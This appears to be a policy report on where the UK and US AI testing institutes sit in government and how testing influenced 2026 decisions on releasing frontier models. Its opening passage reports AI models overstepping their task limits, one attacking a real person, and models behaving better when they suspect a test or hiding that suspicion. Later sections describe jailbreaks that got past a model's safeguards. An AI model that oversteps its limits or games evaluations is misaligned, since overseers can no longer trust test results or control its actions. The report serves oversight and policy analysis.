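Both problems appeared in UK AISI's simulations. In 89% of runs, GPT-6 Astra's reasoning described its tools' results as fabricated, so its 32% attack rate is hard to interpret. The model still broke the limits of its task. Järviniemi and colleagues advise evaluators to treat such behaviour as important evidence even when the model suspects a simulation. The July incident supports that advice, because Mythos 5 attacked a real person while its reasoning described the person as simulated.

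The opposite bias affects the apparent improvement in Anthropic's models. Mythos 5 considered in only 2% of runs that it might be in an alignment test. The newer Claude models did so much more often and attacked far less. Better training could explain their behavior, but so could greater awareness of being tested. UK AISI and Anthropic disagree about the reason, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). Järviniemi and colleagues say they cannot confidently attribute the improvement to training. Unlike UK AISI, Anthropic knows how it trained the models, but caution is sounder while both explanations predict the same scores.

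Different simulations also produce very different estimates of risk. Anthropic's tests found severely harmful actions in about 30% of Mythos 5.1's runs, down from roughly 80% for its predecessor, according to Ticong. UK AISI's figures for the delivery of malicious code were 0.3% for Mythos 5.1 and 60% for its predecessor. The numbers need not match, because the two organisations counted different things in different scenarios. Both found an improvement, but a minister could not use either result to determine how often Mythos 5.1 would do something seriously harmful.

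Counting the remarks in a model's reasoning about being tested probably understates how often it suspects a test, because Anthropic's system card for Mythos 5 says the model was sometimes aware of being tested without saying so. Anthropic also ran experiments that suppressed the internal signals associated with that awareness. If a model behaves well in an ordinary test but attacks once those signals are suppressed, its good behaviour probably depended on recognising the test. An institute would need access to the model's internals to run that experiment.

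## To whom do the institutes report, and what does a reporting line change?

When testers find a dangerous ability, someone with the power to act has to hear about it in time. By late 2026, UK AISI's findings passed through the office that serves the prime minister. CAISI still formally reported to the commerce secretary through a standards agency, but two White House officials had gained a share in running CAISI.

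### How the British institute moved to the centre

In November 2023 the UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute* said the institute put the Frontier AI Taskforce "on a permanent footing". Ministers created the institute without an act of Parliament, so later ministers could move or close it without one.

The taskforce's chair had reported jointly to the prime minister and the science secretary. As the institute became established within DSIT, its reporting line gained more layers. The UK government's *Interim Director General, Artificial Intelligence* shows that from August 2025 Oliver Ilott, the institute's founding director, was responsible for both "AI opportunities" and UK AISI, so the same official promoted AI and supervised the people looking for its dangers. Ilott's own reporting line ran to the department's top civil servant and then to the science secretary.

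Andy Burnham became prime minister in July 2026 and broke up DSIT within days. On 21 July his government announced that Antonia Romeo, the cabinet secretary and Britain's most senior civil servant, would lead a new Office for the Prime Minister and the Cabinet (OPMC). A commission of the Institute for Government, a think tank, had recommended such an office in 2024 (Markson, 2026, *Antonia Romeo to lead new Office for the PM and Cabinet*).

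The UK government's *Machinery of Government changes*, a fact sheet of 22 July, says that responsibility for UK AISI will move to the Cabinet Office. The government's *AI to power change at the heart of government*, a press release of 24 July, says it will move to the OPMC. The two statements are compatible because the OPMC contains the prime minister's office at No. 10 and the core Cabinet Office functions that serve the prime minister and cabinet.

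Neither document names the official to whom the institute's director, Henry de Zoete, reports, but it is probably Romeo. The minister most directly concerned is Kanishka Narayan. In a September letter, the Commons science committee addressed him as Minister for Artificial Intelligence in both the Cabinet Office and the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade, which combines the old business department with DSIT's science work. Narayan attends Cabinet but runs neither department. Louise Haigh is the minister who heads the Cabinet Office, according to the UK government's *Ministerial Appointments* (2026), and is also First Secretary of State.

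The OPMC also contains a new AI Taskforce, separate from the 2023 one, to spread AI through public services and promote growth. Narayan leads it, and its chair, the former chief scientific adviser Lord Vallance, reports directly to Burnham. The press release mentions UK AISI but does not place it under the Taskforce. But Narayan is responsible for both AI adoption and AI security, so a minister now has the same combination of responsibilities that Ilott had at DSIT.

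The move had drawbacks. The Institute for Government points out that DSIT had struggled for influence at first and had only just recovered from its own creation when the reorganisation began. The Record reports that the changes separated AI security from the government's cyber brief for the first time, because cyber policy went to the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport. A finding about a model's hacking ability now concerns more departments than it did in June.

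### The American line

Formally, CAISI's director reports to the director of NIST, who reports to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, who reports to the president. Axios' *Trump AI security agency head resigns* (2026) reports that Chris Fall resigned as CAISI's director about three months after taking the job. NIST's director, Arvind Raman, became CAISI's acting director in July 2026 while continuing to oversee the centre from NIST. This removes a step from the reporting line but leaves CAISI without a separate head to argue its case to NIST.

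Meanwhile, a second reporting line had formed, to the White House. Reuters, relaying a report by The Information, says that in about April 2026 Lutnick invited Michael Kratsios, director of the Office of Science and Technology Policy, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, to co-manage CAISI. The three senior CAISI officials whom the administration planned in October to move to the White House would report to the two men.

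A White House official blamed the planned move on coordination problems with the Commerce Department, while a senior Commerce official said that Lutnick had issued the original invitation. Each official's account makes their own side look good, so the cause of the dispute is uncertain. In both accounts, Kratsios and Cairncross have a part in managing CAISI. CAISI's mission, as published on NIST's page, does not mention this role and lists Kratsios's office as one of several bodies with which the centre is supposed to "coordinate".

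### The Super Intelligence Force

On 4 October 2026 President Trump announced a task force to coordinate federal work on AI. He called it the Super Intelligence Force and chose Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to chair it. The Associated Press' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton to lead* (2026) lists three other members:

- Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection and competition law
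- Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer
- Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office

*Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026) adds Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. The Force reports to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles.

*White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) reports that the Force formally adopted its charter in mid-October. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) dates the adoption to the Force's first official meeting, on 15 October, and says it began a 120-day window for deciding how the government should handle the technology. Counting from that day, the window closes on 12 February 2027. The meeting did not discuss new laws or rules.

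These reports describe no seat for CAISI on the Force, and the Associated Press does not list Lutnick as a member. The centre is indirectly connected to the Force through Cairncross, who will run one of the Force's working groups with Clayton, on a voluntary accord that AI companies signed in September. The three CAISI officials will work for him if they move as planned.

Some of the Force's work overlaps with CAISI's. Michael will build a system through which companies give the government early warning of hacks, jailbreaks and other problems, although CAISI is supposed to be industry's main contact for testing. The Force also plans to ask the president's science advisers for a report on the dangers of AI, including cybersecurity, biosecurity, and "model control and accountability", the last of which is not part of CAISI's mission. CAISI could supply evidence for the report but will not decide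 its conclusions.

### Nine governments compared

By early 2026, seven other governments had set up institutes or offices doing comparable work. The table shows their arrangements at that time, and the British and American ones as of autumn 2026. It lists ministers by post because the people in those posts change often.

| Government | Host body | Responsible minister | Legal basis |
|---|---|---|---|
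| UK | OPMC, in the Cabinet Office | Minister for AI, with the Minister for the Cabinet Office | Ministerial decision |
| US | NIST, in the Department of Commerce | Secretary of Commerce | Departmental decision; NIST itself has a statute |
| EU | European Commission's digital department, which contains the AI Office | Executive vice-president for technology | Commission decision of 2024 and the AI Act |
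| Japan | Information-technology Promotion Agency | Minister of Economy, Trade and Industry, with other ministries | Government decision; the agency has a statute |
| South Korea | Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute | Minister of Science and ICT | AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026 |
| Singapore | Digital Trust Centre at Nanyang Technological University | Minister for Digital Development and Information | Government designation |
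| Canada | Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada | Minister of AI and Digital Innovation | Government decision |
| India | IndiaAI Mission, working through a network of institutions | Minister of Electronics and Information Technology | Government decision |
| Australia | Department of Industry, Science and Resources | Minister for Industry and Innovation | Government decision |

Only the European and South Korean bodies are based on a law about AI. Elsewhere, a minister can change the institute's task or its host without asking the legislature. A law establishing the host agency gives the institute limited protection. US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick could not abolish NIST by announcement, but he used one to rename its AI centre and rewrite the centre's mission.

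Britain is the only one of the nine whose testers work in the office of the head of government. Most of the others work under a science, industry or digital ministry, which usually also has to help the country's technology companies grow.

### What a reporting line controls

Whoever is at the top of an institute's reporting line can set its priorities. As science secretary, Peter Kyle removed bias from UK AISI's remit in the same announcement that changed its name. A superior can also change priorities less visibly, by asking for one study before another. If six specialists spend the autumn comparing Chinese models with American ones, they cannot also test whether a new American model helps with biological weapons.

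The reporting line also determines who pays. DSIT set UK AISI's original budget, although the Treasury announced the extra £120 million in October. In the United States, Congress caps CAISI's funding, and the Commerce Department can spend less than the cap. White House officials can give CAISI more work but cannot move Commerce's money to it on their own authority.

An official who sees a finding early has time to check it, prepare a response or argue that it is unimportant. More senior officials often see only a summary. Suppose testers write that a model took over a network in 6 of 20 attempts using ordinary tools. A department that wants the model on the market might tell its minister that the model showed "some improvement in cyber skills under test conditions". Both statements are true, but a minister who reads only the second is unlikely to treat the finding as urgent. Some summarizing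 is useful because ministers can't read every transcript. The institute can limit what is lost by attaching its own wording to any summary sent to the minister.

A reporting line can delay a warning even when nobody means to. If a warning passes through four offices and each takes half a day to handle it, it arrives after two days. If each office also has a 10% chance of overlooking it, the chance that it reaches the top is 0.9⁴, or about 66%. Sending the same report to all four offices at once would take half a day, and no single office could stop it. But more people would then know a dangerous secret, and some would receive warnings that a second test might have shown to be wrong.

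Control over publication became a public dispute in the United States. Unnamed sources told the Wall Street Journal that the June halt to CAISI's public reports was meant to last while the government carried out Executive Order 14409, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. In a letter that month, the Office of Senator Budd (2026) asked the White House to let CAISI publish "to the extent possible", arguing that open findings help other researchers and steer businesses away from unsafe Chinese models.

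The letter also says that the order lets the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decide when to share classified assessments with developers and researchers. The White House order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, is less clear. It calls for a threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model" and for sharing assessments "as appropriate", then says the NSA director will make "such a determination". That phrase most naturally refers to deciding which models are covered. If it also includes sharing, an intelligence official controls what outside scientists may learn from the assessments.

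UK AISI has published bad news about itself despite being close to the prime minister. It released its account of the July test that attacked real people after the government had announced the move to the centre of government. One report is not much evidence, and the affected open-source project could have made the incident public anyway.

### An urgent finding, four days before release

Suppose testers discover on a Monday that an American model can break into networks through an unknown flaw in remote-access software used by hospitals. The model succeeds in 6 of 20 attempts, and its developer plans to release it on Friday. The government now has to deal with both a dangerous model and a software flaw that attackers might find without it.

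In the UK, the testers repeat the attack on Monday, read the transcripts for signs of cheating, and tell de Zoete. Their most important call that day is to the developer, because the developer can fix the safeguards or postpone the release, and UK AISI has no power to order it to do either.

On Tuesday the institute reports the software flaw to the National Cyber Security Centre, which can check it and contact the software's maker. The centre is part of GCHQ, which the foreign secretary is responsible for. Meanwhile, De Zoete's warning about the model goes to Romeo and Narayan. If the two reports stay separate, one minister may learn that hospital software has a serious flaw and another that a model can exploit it, without either seeing how urgent the combination is.

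By Wednesday somebody has to bring the departments together. The health department must know which hospitals use the software, and the culture department now handles cyber policy. Before July the science secretary was responsible for both cyber policy and UK AISI, and could have brought the two teams together. The Cabinet Office does not directly control the other departments, but coordinating them is one of its normal jobs, and Haigh or Narayan can raise the matter with Burnham without going through another department.

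On Thursday Burnham or Narayan can ask the company to wait and can alert Washington. If the company refuses, hospitals can still disconnect the software or limit who can access it until a repair is ready.

In the US, CAISI's testers also start by repeating the attack and calling the developer. The formal warning goes to Raman, in his two roles, who passes it to Lutnick. Kratsios and Cairncross, at the White House, would expect to hear at about the same time. If they don't, the White House may first learn of the problem from the developer.

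On Tuesday the NSA becomes involved. Under the order, its director decides whether the model is a covered frontier model, consulting Cairncross as well as the president's assistant for science and technology, the director of the cybersecurity agency CISA, and defence officials. The Commerce Department is consulted on the design of the testing process, but the order does not name it among those the director must consult on this decision. So the agency that found the danger may have no formal say in how the government classifies the model.

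Classification could also slow the work. If the NSA classifies the attack method, CAISI staff without clearances may lose access to the details of their own finding, and the developer may need cleared employees to receive them.

The order's 30-day access window closes before a developer shares a covered model with other trusted partners, and so well before the wider release. In this example, selected banks or power companies may already be using the model by Monday. That would help them look for flaws, but it also means more people could misuse or leak the model.

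The United States has a process in place for handling the software flaw, whatever happens to the model. By Wednesday the flaw should be with a clearinghouse that the order required the Treasury to form with the NSA, CISA and the national cyber director. The clearinghouse is meant to confirm software flaws and coordinate the distribution of repairs. CISA can warn federal agencies and hospitals.

By Thursday the question may have reached Clayton, Wiles or Trump. The order does not authorise mandatory licensing or approval of new models, so under it they too can only ask the company to wait, but it is hard for a company to refuse a request from its own country's president.

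The American route offers more ways to reach the top of government and more technical help, but several officials could each assume that another is in charge. Britain has a clearer route to the prime minister but less influence over the company, and it may not see the model in time because its early access can depend on Washington. Both governments could save a day by agreeing beforehand on one official to lead and a list of people who immediately receive the testers' original report.

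### Knowing the right people

Findings can reach leaders by routes that an organisation chart does not show. In August 2025 Jade Leung, UK AISI's chief technology officer, also became the prime minister's AI adviser. The UK government's *Appointment of Jade Leung as the Prime Minister’s AI adviser* says that she would report directly to the prime minister and the science secretary. She could therefore tell the prime minister about an alarming result before the formal report had passed up through several layers of DSIT.

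Such access is fast, but it depends on one person's judgement of what deserves attention. Leung's job as adviser included helping the country benefit from AI as well as prepare for its effects, so she had to weigh her institute's warnings against her other advice. Such access can also end abruptly. AISI's website still listed her in both posts in June 2026, but a month later Burnham was the new prime minister and the post of science secretary no longer existed in its old form. The July fact sheet promises a prime ministerial adviser on AI but doesn't name one, so Leung's advisory role under Burnham is unconfirmed.

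The institute's personal link to GCHQ has also changed. Adam Beaumont came from GCHQ to replace Ilott as head of the institute, and in *UK AISI hires ex-GCHQ AI chief as interim director*, Transformer expected the appointment to strengthen the institute's ties with the intelligence agencies. By 21 August 2026 he was returning to GCHQ, according to UKTN's *AI Security Institute adds new executives to top team* (2026). His successor, de Zoete, is a technology founder and long-standing government adviser who helped set up the institute. Beaumont may remain a useful contact, but he no longer decides what UK AISI tests or which of its findings GCHQ hears about first.

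Influence in Washington has shifted even faster. In June, Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) described power passing from David Sacks and Sriram Krishnan, who had shaped Trump's AI policy, to a wider group that included Lutnick. By October, Trump had put Clayton in charge of coordinating that policy. A CAISI official who had built a good relationship with Sacks's staff in the spring would have had to build new relationships twice by then.

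An institute with informal access to a leader can get that leader's attention. The leader can also instruct the institute informally, without taking formal responsibility, which makes it harder for legislators to find out who made a decision. After the OpenAI agents' attack on Hugging Face, the Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026) put questions to Narayan, the minister formally responsible, and gave him a deadline to reply. The letter from the Office of Senator Budd about CAISI's reports went to Cairncross and Kratsios, with a copy to Lutnick, whose department runs CAISI.

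## How much did testing influence US decisions on new models in 2026?

In June 2026 the US government forced Anthropic to withdraw its two newest models and persuaded OpenAI to hold back one of its own. By 9 July it had let both companies release the models, although Anthropic could still offer one of its two only to selected organisations. Test results had little visible influence on the decisions to restrict the models. They mattered more when officials lifted the restrictions, and CAISI did much of the testing for that stage.

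| Date | Decision | Who decided | Legal basis | CAISI's known part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 June | Bar foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Commerce Secretary Lutnick, at President Trump's direction | Export Control Reform Act of 2018 | Apparently tested the model days earlier |
| 25–26 June | Limit GPT-5.6 to about 20 companies | OpenAI, at the request of two White House offices | None | Unclear |
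| 26 June | Reopen Mythos 5 to more than 100 US institutions | Lutnick | The same act | Held technical talks with Anthropic |
| 30 June | Lift the controls on both Anthropic models | Commerce Department, after other agencies agreed | The same act | Tested the old and new safeguards |
| 7 July | Release GPT-5.6 widely | OpenAI, after talks with officials | None | Ran additional tests |

### Mythos Preview in the spring

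Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April but did not put it on general sale. The model could find unknown flaws in software and link several of them into a working attack. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) describes how the company first gave it to 12 American technology and finance firms, then to about 40 more software companies, so that they could repair their products before criminals had a similar tool. Anthropic consulted US security agencies about the larger group, but no law required it to restrict the model.

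Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent led the government's response, largely because he feared attacks on the financial system. In late April the Office of the National Cyber Director held two meetings with companies and trade groups. Officials were also considering a plan for the Pentagon to safety-test any model that federal, state or local governments used, according to Axios' *Trump administration considering safety review for new AI models* (2026).

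CAISI could not compete for that job. In April the White House removed its new head, the former Anthropic researcher Collin Burns, after four days, which Transformer attributes partly to the administration's hostility to Anthropic. It is unclear whether CAISI had tested Mythos Preview by then. Dozens of private companies had full access to the model before CISA did. *CISA now has full Mythos Preview access, people familiar say* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that CISA got it only in about the second week of June.

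### The order of 12 June

By then officials also objected that Anthropic had added about 50 organisations to the 111, many of them overseas, that they had approved to get Mythos. The additions included a South Korean telecoms company that the administration suspected of links to China. According to Axios' *They screwed us* (2026), the White House says it threatened export controls over this, while a source close to Anthropic said it had cut off the telecoms company without needing a threat. The NSA was pressing for emergency export controls even before Anthropic released its next models.

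Those models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, came out on 9 June and share one underlying model. Fable, the version for general sale, has strong safeguards, and trusted partners get Mythos, which has fewer. Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, then bypassed some of Fable's safeguards. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned this on 11 June during a White House call about something else, and officials referred him to Bessent. The next day Lutnick phoned Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, at Trump's direction, according to Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026). The written order reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m., and both models were offline by 10 p.m.

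Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, by which the Commerce Department privately tells a company that it needs an export licence. The department often sends such letters to chip exporters, but Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) calls the breadth of this one unprecedented. The letter covered every foreign national anywhere, including Anthropic's own foreign staff. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it withdrew the models from everyone. When Amodei called back to explain what the letter would do, Lutnick replied that this was the goal. Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) reports that specialists questioned whether the letter was legal, because customers use the models over the internet and export rules do not cover remote access.

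The best-known technical evidence was Amazon's report, and it was weak. The researchers had used a jailbreak to get Fable to identify several software flaws and write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 found the same flaws, and that every model the company tried could write the same exploit, including its small Haiku 4.5. If so, the jailbreak gave attackers nothing they couldn't already get elsewhere. Anthropic has an obvious interest in this result, but more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts supported its position in an open letter, and others can easily repeat the comparison.

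Transformer reports that CAISI seems to have tested the model days before it went offline, and that CAISI's director, Chris Fall, received a briefing on what the model could do. But it concludes that CAISI was "only peripherally involved" and attributes the outcome to a struggle for influence among the president's adviser David Sacks, White House chief of staff Susie Wiles, Bessent, several business leaders and, to a lesser extent, Lutnick. Axios puts Lutnick at the centre. Neither outlet says that a CAISI finding prompted the order.

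Accounts also differ on how long the government spent trying to avoid an order. NDTV's *Inside 24-Hour Talks That Led White House To Act* describes about a day of efforts to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model voluntarily. Herrera and Nolan's source, a person familiar with Anthropic, said the warning came without notice on the Friday, with a 90-minute deadline. A day is too short for a full evaluation, but CAISI could probably have run Amazon's prompts on a few rival models in an afternoon, which would have shown Lutnick whether Fable posed a special danger.

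A US official told Axios that the government had run its own tests, but it is unclear which agency ran them or whether they came before the order. In *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (18 June 2026), four members of Congress asked Lutnick which evaluations he had based his decision on, who had prepared them, and whether the department had held other models to the same standard.

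Officials gave several reasons for the order. Lutnick wrote to Amodei that military intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia might deploy the models. Sacks complained that Anthropic had "prioritized the continued offering of the consumer model over safety", as quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic meeting with White House to resolve Mythos and Fable AI restrictions*. Another official said that Anthropic had failed to "honor" Executive Order 14409, although the testing arrangements in that executive order are voluntary. Anthropic says that the government had explicitly approved Fable's release. Only Lutnick described a danger from the models, and that danger depends on who might obtain them as well as on what they can do.

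### How Anthropic's models came back

CAISI played a larger part in what followed. Anthropic sent engineers to Washington, and Fall began holding technical meetings with them and administration officials. According to the US official who spoke to Axios, the company wanted to prove that it had already solved the problem. CAISI and the NSA told Anthropic that its changes were not good enough, and the company made more.

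The eventual fix was a new classifier, which Anthropic says blocks Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases but stops harmless coding requests more often. The company also says that CAISI's researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong".

Both accounts say that CAISI tested the safeguards before the controls ended, although the official's makes the government look rigorous and Anthropic's makes its product look safe. They could also both be right about the safeguards' quality, since strong safeguards can still have one flaw that needs fixing. But if CAISI did think well of the old safeguards, the government's own testers had a higher opinion of Fable than the order implied.

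Mythos 5 returned before Fable, although it had fewer safeguards. On 26 June Lutnick allowed Anthropic to give Mythos 5 to more than 100 American companies and agencies, as Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) reported, while Fable stayed banned for four more days. He could restrict Mythos to a list of named users, which he reserved the right to change "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), but he could not do that with a consumer product such as Fable. The official reason for the limited release was a review of "diversion risks", the chance that the model would reach the wrong people. A test of the model's abilities can show how much harm diversion would do, but not how likely it is.

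Bessent and Wiles also wanted the dispute to end, and pressed the Commerce Department to work with Anthropic on reopening access, according to Transformer. The testers influenced what Anthropic had to fix, and probably how long that took, but senior officials had already decided to look for a way to restore access. Transformer's view that CAISI's evaluations had little influence describes the original order better than it describes these fixes.

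### The delay to GPT-5.6

The restriction on OpenAI came before release and without a legal order. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reports that the Office of the National Cyber Director and the Office of Science and Technology Policy asked the company to release the model first to a small group of government-approved partners. A source gave the model's "Mythos-like" capability as the reason. Lutnick also spoke to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, to make sure that all relevant parts of government had tested and approved the model.

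OpenAI's own results partly supported the comparison with Mythos. *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that the model was competitive with Mythos Preview on ExploitBench, a test of hacking skill, while writing about a third as many tokens. But when OpenAI tested the model on the Chromium and Firefox browsers, the model found bugs and some building blocks of an attack without producing a complete, working attack. OpenAI rated the model below "Critical", the highest level on its scale of cyber risk.

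OpenAI had been previewing the model to the government for a month but had not expected officials to approve each customer, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). It agreed to the request but said such a process should not become the default. CAISI then ran more tests, and OpenAI kept technical experts in Washington to answer questions. On 7 July a source told Axios that the administration had given the company its approval (*Scoop*, 2026), and the wide release followed two days later.

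A White House official disputed that description, saying that "no such permission is required or granted" and that decisions about releases "rest entirely with the companies". This is legally correct, but OpenAI had just seen the government take a competitor's models off the market in a single evening, so refusing would have been a considerable risk.

A test can affect a release through its results or by delaying the release until the test is finished. The 13 days between GPT-5.6's limited and general releases show that testing caused a delay. No published finding explains why the model was ready for general release on 9 July but not on 26 June, although CAISI may have reported problems that OpenAI fixed.

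The two cases also suggest that test results did not determine how severe the restrictions were. UK AISI had repeatedly found universal jailbreaks for OpenAI's GPT-5.6, whereas Anthropic said on 30 June that nobody had yet found one for Fable. Yet Anthropic received a legal order with threats of criminal penalties, while OpenAI received a request. Timing explains some of this difference, because Fable was already on sale and OpenAI could fix GPT-5.6 before its public release.

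### What Britain did with the same models

On 16 June, four days after the American order, a minister told the House of Lords that UK AISI was one of "only a handful of organisations" with access to both models before their release, according to UK Parliament's record. She said the institute had used this access to identify risks in advance, and that the government had then worked with the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) to advise companies and regulators. UK AISI and the NCSC also published joint guidance on preparing cyber defences for frontier AI.

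The minister mainly argued that many basic security measures would make the new models less effective as weapons. The NCSC's November findings on AI-assisted attacks support that advice, although the centre was partly assessing its own work.

One peer said that UK AISI had found ways round the models' safeguards, including some that could yield instructions for making dangerous substances, and that Anthropic had released the models anyway. The peer asked for a legal power to delay or prevent such launches. The minister did not offer one, saying that existing regulators in each sector were best placed to manage the risks. When asked whether the US would lift its controls once Anthropic fixed the jailbreak, she said the UK government was in touch with the Americans but that the decision was not hers to discuss.

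In these months British testing therefore shaped what defenders were told, but not who could use the models. British users lost access to both models on 12 June because of a decision in Washington. What UK AISI told ministers privately is not public. Transformer says the institute has more influence across government than CAISI does, and the joint guidance supports this. But British ministers never had to decide whether to withdraw a product worth billions of dollars, so nobody knows whether they would have followed their testers' advice.

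### Later releases

The administration finished its voluntary testing framework in August but had not published it by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). In July, Transformer had relayed reports that CAISI would have a "crucial" role in the voluntary standards. DiMolfetta's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (2026) reports that by late August the NSA had taken a key role in the testing programme and wanted access to "all" models. The government also now approves the partner lists for both companies' restricted early-access programmes, according to The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access*, which relays CNBC's reporting, although the White House calls participation voluntary.

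The clearest later case of test results shaping a release is GPT-6 Astra, in September, and the tests were OpenAI's own. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes it as the first OpenAI model to reach the Critical level. With suitable tools, it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026) reports that OpenAI strengthened its protections and at first limited the model to businesses so that they could fix their weaknesses. A threshold set beforehand changed how OpenAI released the model, but OpenAI both wrote the threshold and judged whether the model had crossed it.

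In September, the White House asked that new models be kept from UK AISI until American testing was complete. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) quotes a senior official as saying that the request reflected US policy "with every new frontier model that comes out". Three of the models were already on sale when the request became public, so the policy delayed British testing without holding back their release.

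The most recent delay was also a company's own decision. On 30 November Anthropic postponed its next frontier model by six weeks to improve security, and Amodei said he might extend the delay if he was not satisfied with progress by January, according to CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026). CAISI publishes so little that it may have changed other releases without outsiders knowing.

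### Why CAISI had so small a part in the June order

CAISI's distance from the president is one possible reason, but the evidence for it is mixed. Jassy reached a cabinet member within a day, whereas a warning from Fall had to pass through NIST and Lutnick to reach the White House. But Lutnick signed the order himself, so CAISI's findings only had to reach the head of its own department. The NSA has far more standing in national security than CAISI, yet its request for controls succeeded only after Amazon's warning. CAISI's role also grew in the second half of June, although its place in the hierarchy didn't change.

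CAISI's lack of legal authority explains more. Nobody had to ask for its assessment or respond to it. Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce under secretary whose bureau handles export controls, took part in the discussions before the order. He and Fall worked for the same department, but only Kessler's office had a power that Lutnick needed. However, Bessent had no formal responsibility for AI testing, and two White House offices got OpenAI to wait without using any legal power. A law requiring a written CAISI assessment would have forced Lutnick to consider whether other models could do what Fable could, but he could still have signed the order.

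There is also good evidence that politics mattered. Earlier in the year, Anthropic had refused to let the Pentagon use its models for autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance, and the government had labelled it a "supply chain risk". One administration official said of the Fable dispute, "They screwed us". A source familiar with the administration's thinking told Axios that an "attitude fix" might be enough if Anthropic couldn't make its models impossible to jailbreak. Parts of the NSA also lost access to Mythos 5 that month amid the supply chain dispute (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access amid Anthropic supply chain dispute*). Worry about foreign users would not justify that loss of access.

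Hostility to Anthropic cannot fully explain the decisions, because OpenAI was on better terms with the White House and still had to wait. The administration was worried about the hacking ability of AI models in general. Politics best explains why Anthropic received a sudden legal order and OpenAI received a request. Officials could act without CAISI's advice because CAISI lacked authority. There is weaker evidence that distance affected the decisions.

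The same few officials made all these decisions within a month, so the decisions provide little more evidence than a single case would. Most of the accounts come from unnamed people with reputations to protect. The largest gap in the evidence is CAISI's advice, which remains unpublished. The order may have followed the evaluation after all if Fall told Lutnick that Fable was dangerous, but if Fall said it was no worse than its rivals, Lutnick overruled him.

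The administration's plan to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House may provide another test of how much CAISI's distance from the White House limits its influence. That distance will look more important than it does now if the officials' findings start to change releases while CAISI still has no legal powers.

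## Should the testers sit in a science agency, an intelligence agency or the centre of government?

If three senior CAISI officials move to the White House as planned, they will be closer to the president. But they won't gain the secure computers, intelligence about attackers or reputation for careful measurement that other parts of government have. No agency has everything an institute needs, so the choice of host determines what the institute will have to borrow from others.

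### A science agency

People can use NIST's measurements without trusting its motives, because NIST publishes its methods and invites comments on drafts. It also does not regulate AI companies. A developer therefore risks less by giving NIST a version of its model without safeguards than by giving that version to a regulator, or to an intelligence agency that might keep what it learns for its own use. Publishing methods also lets outsiders find weaknesses. Because CAISI named the benchmarks in its DeepSeek evaluation, readers could see that none of them measured help with biological weapons.

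NIST already has AI specialists too. Transformer reports that CAISI, though small, is widely thought to have some of the strongest technical talent in Washington. OpenAI has asked policymakers for more money and support for the centre, according to ABC News. That suggests the industry trusts it, although companies also have reason to prefer a tester that cannot punish them.

NIST does not gather intelligence, so CAISI has to ask other agencies which groups want a weapon and what is stopping them. Some lawmakers have considered moving CAISI out of its parent department, Commerce, because the department's mission of promoting growth could conflict with safety, according to Transformer.

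How much NIST can disclose also depends on the officials above it. In May 2026 the Commerce Department removed without explanation its website's description of CAISI's agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI. The next month, the administration stopped CAISI from publishing its model assessments.

### An intelligence agency

The NSA collects foreign intelligence, breaks codes and helps protect the government's most sensitive networks. It has secure computers, cleared staff and first-hand knowledge of how attackers work. If it knows that a criminal gang keeps failing at one step of an attack on hospitals, it can test whether a new model would help the gang with that step.

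CAISI found two previously unknown flaws in ChatGPT Agent with far fewer people than the NSA has. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) therefore goes too far in describing the NSA as the only federal agency with the skill and staff to test top models by attacking them. But CAISI cannot match the NSA's experience of code-breaking or of real attacks by foreign states.

The main objection to putting testers in an intelligence agency is that the agency may want to use the abilities it measures. Suppose a model finds a flaw in software that both British hospitals and a hostile army use. A civilian tester would want the maker to fix the flaw quickly, whereas an intelligence agency might want to exploit it first. The WannaCry attack, which disrupted British hospitals in 2017, spread using a hacking tool that Microsoft said was stolen from the NSA. An earlier warning about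 the flaw that the tool exploited would have given hospitals more time to install the fix.

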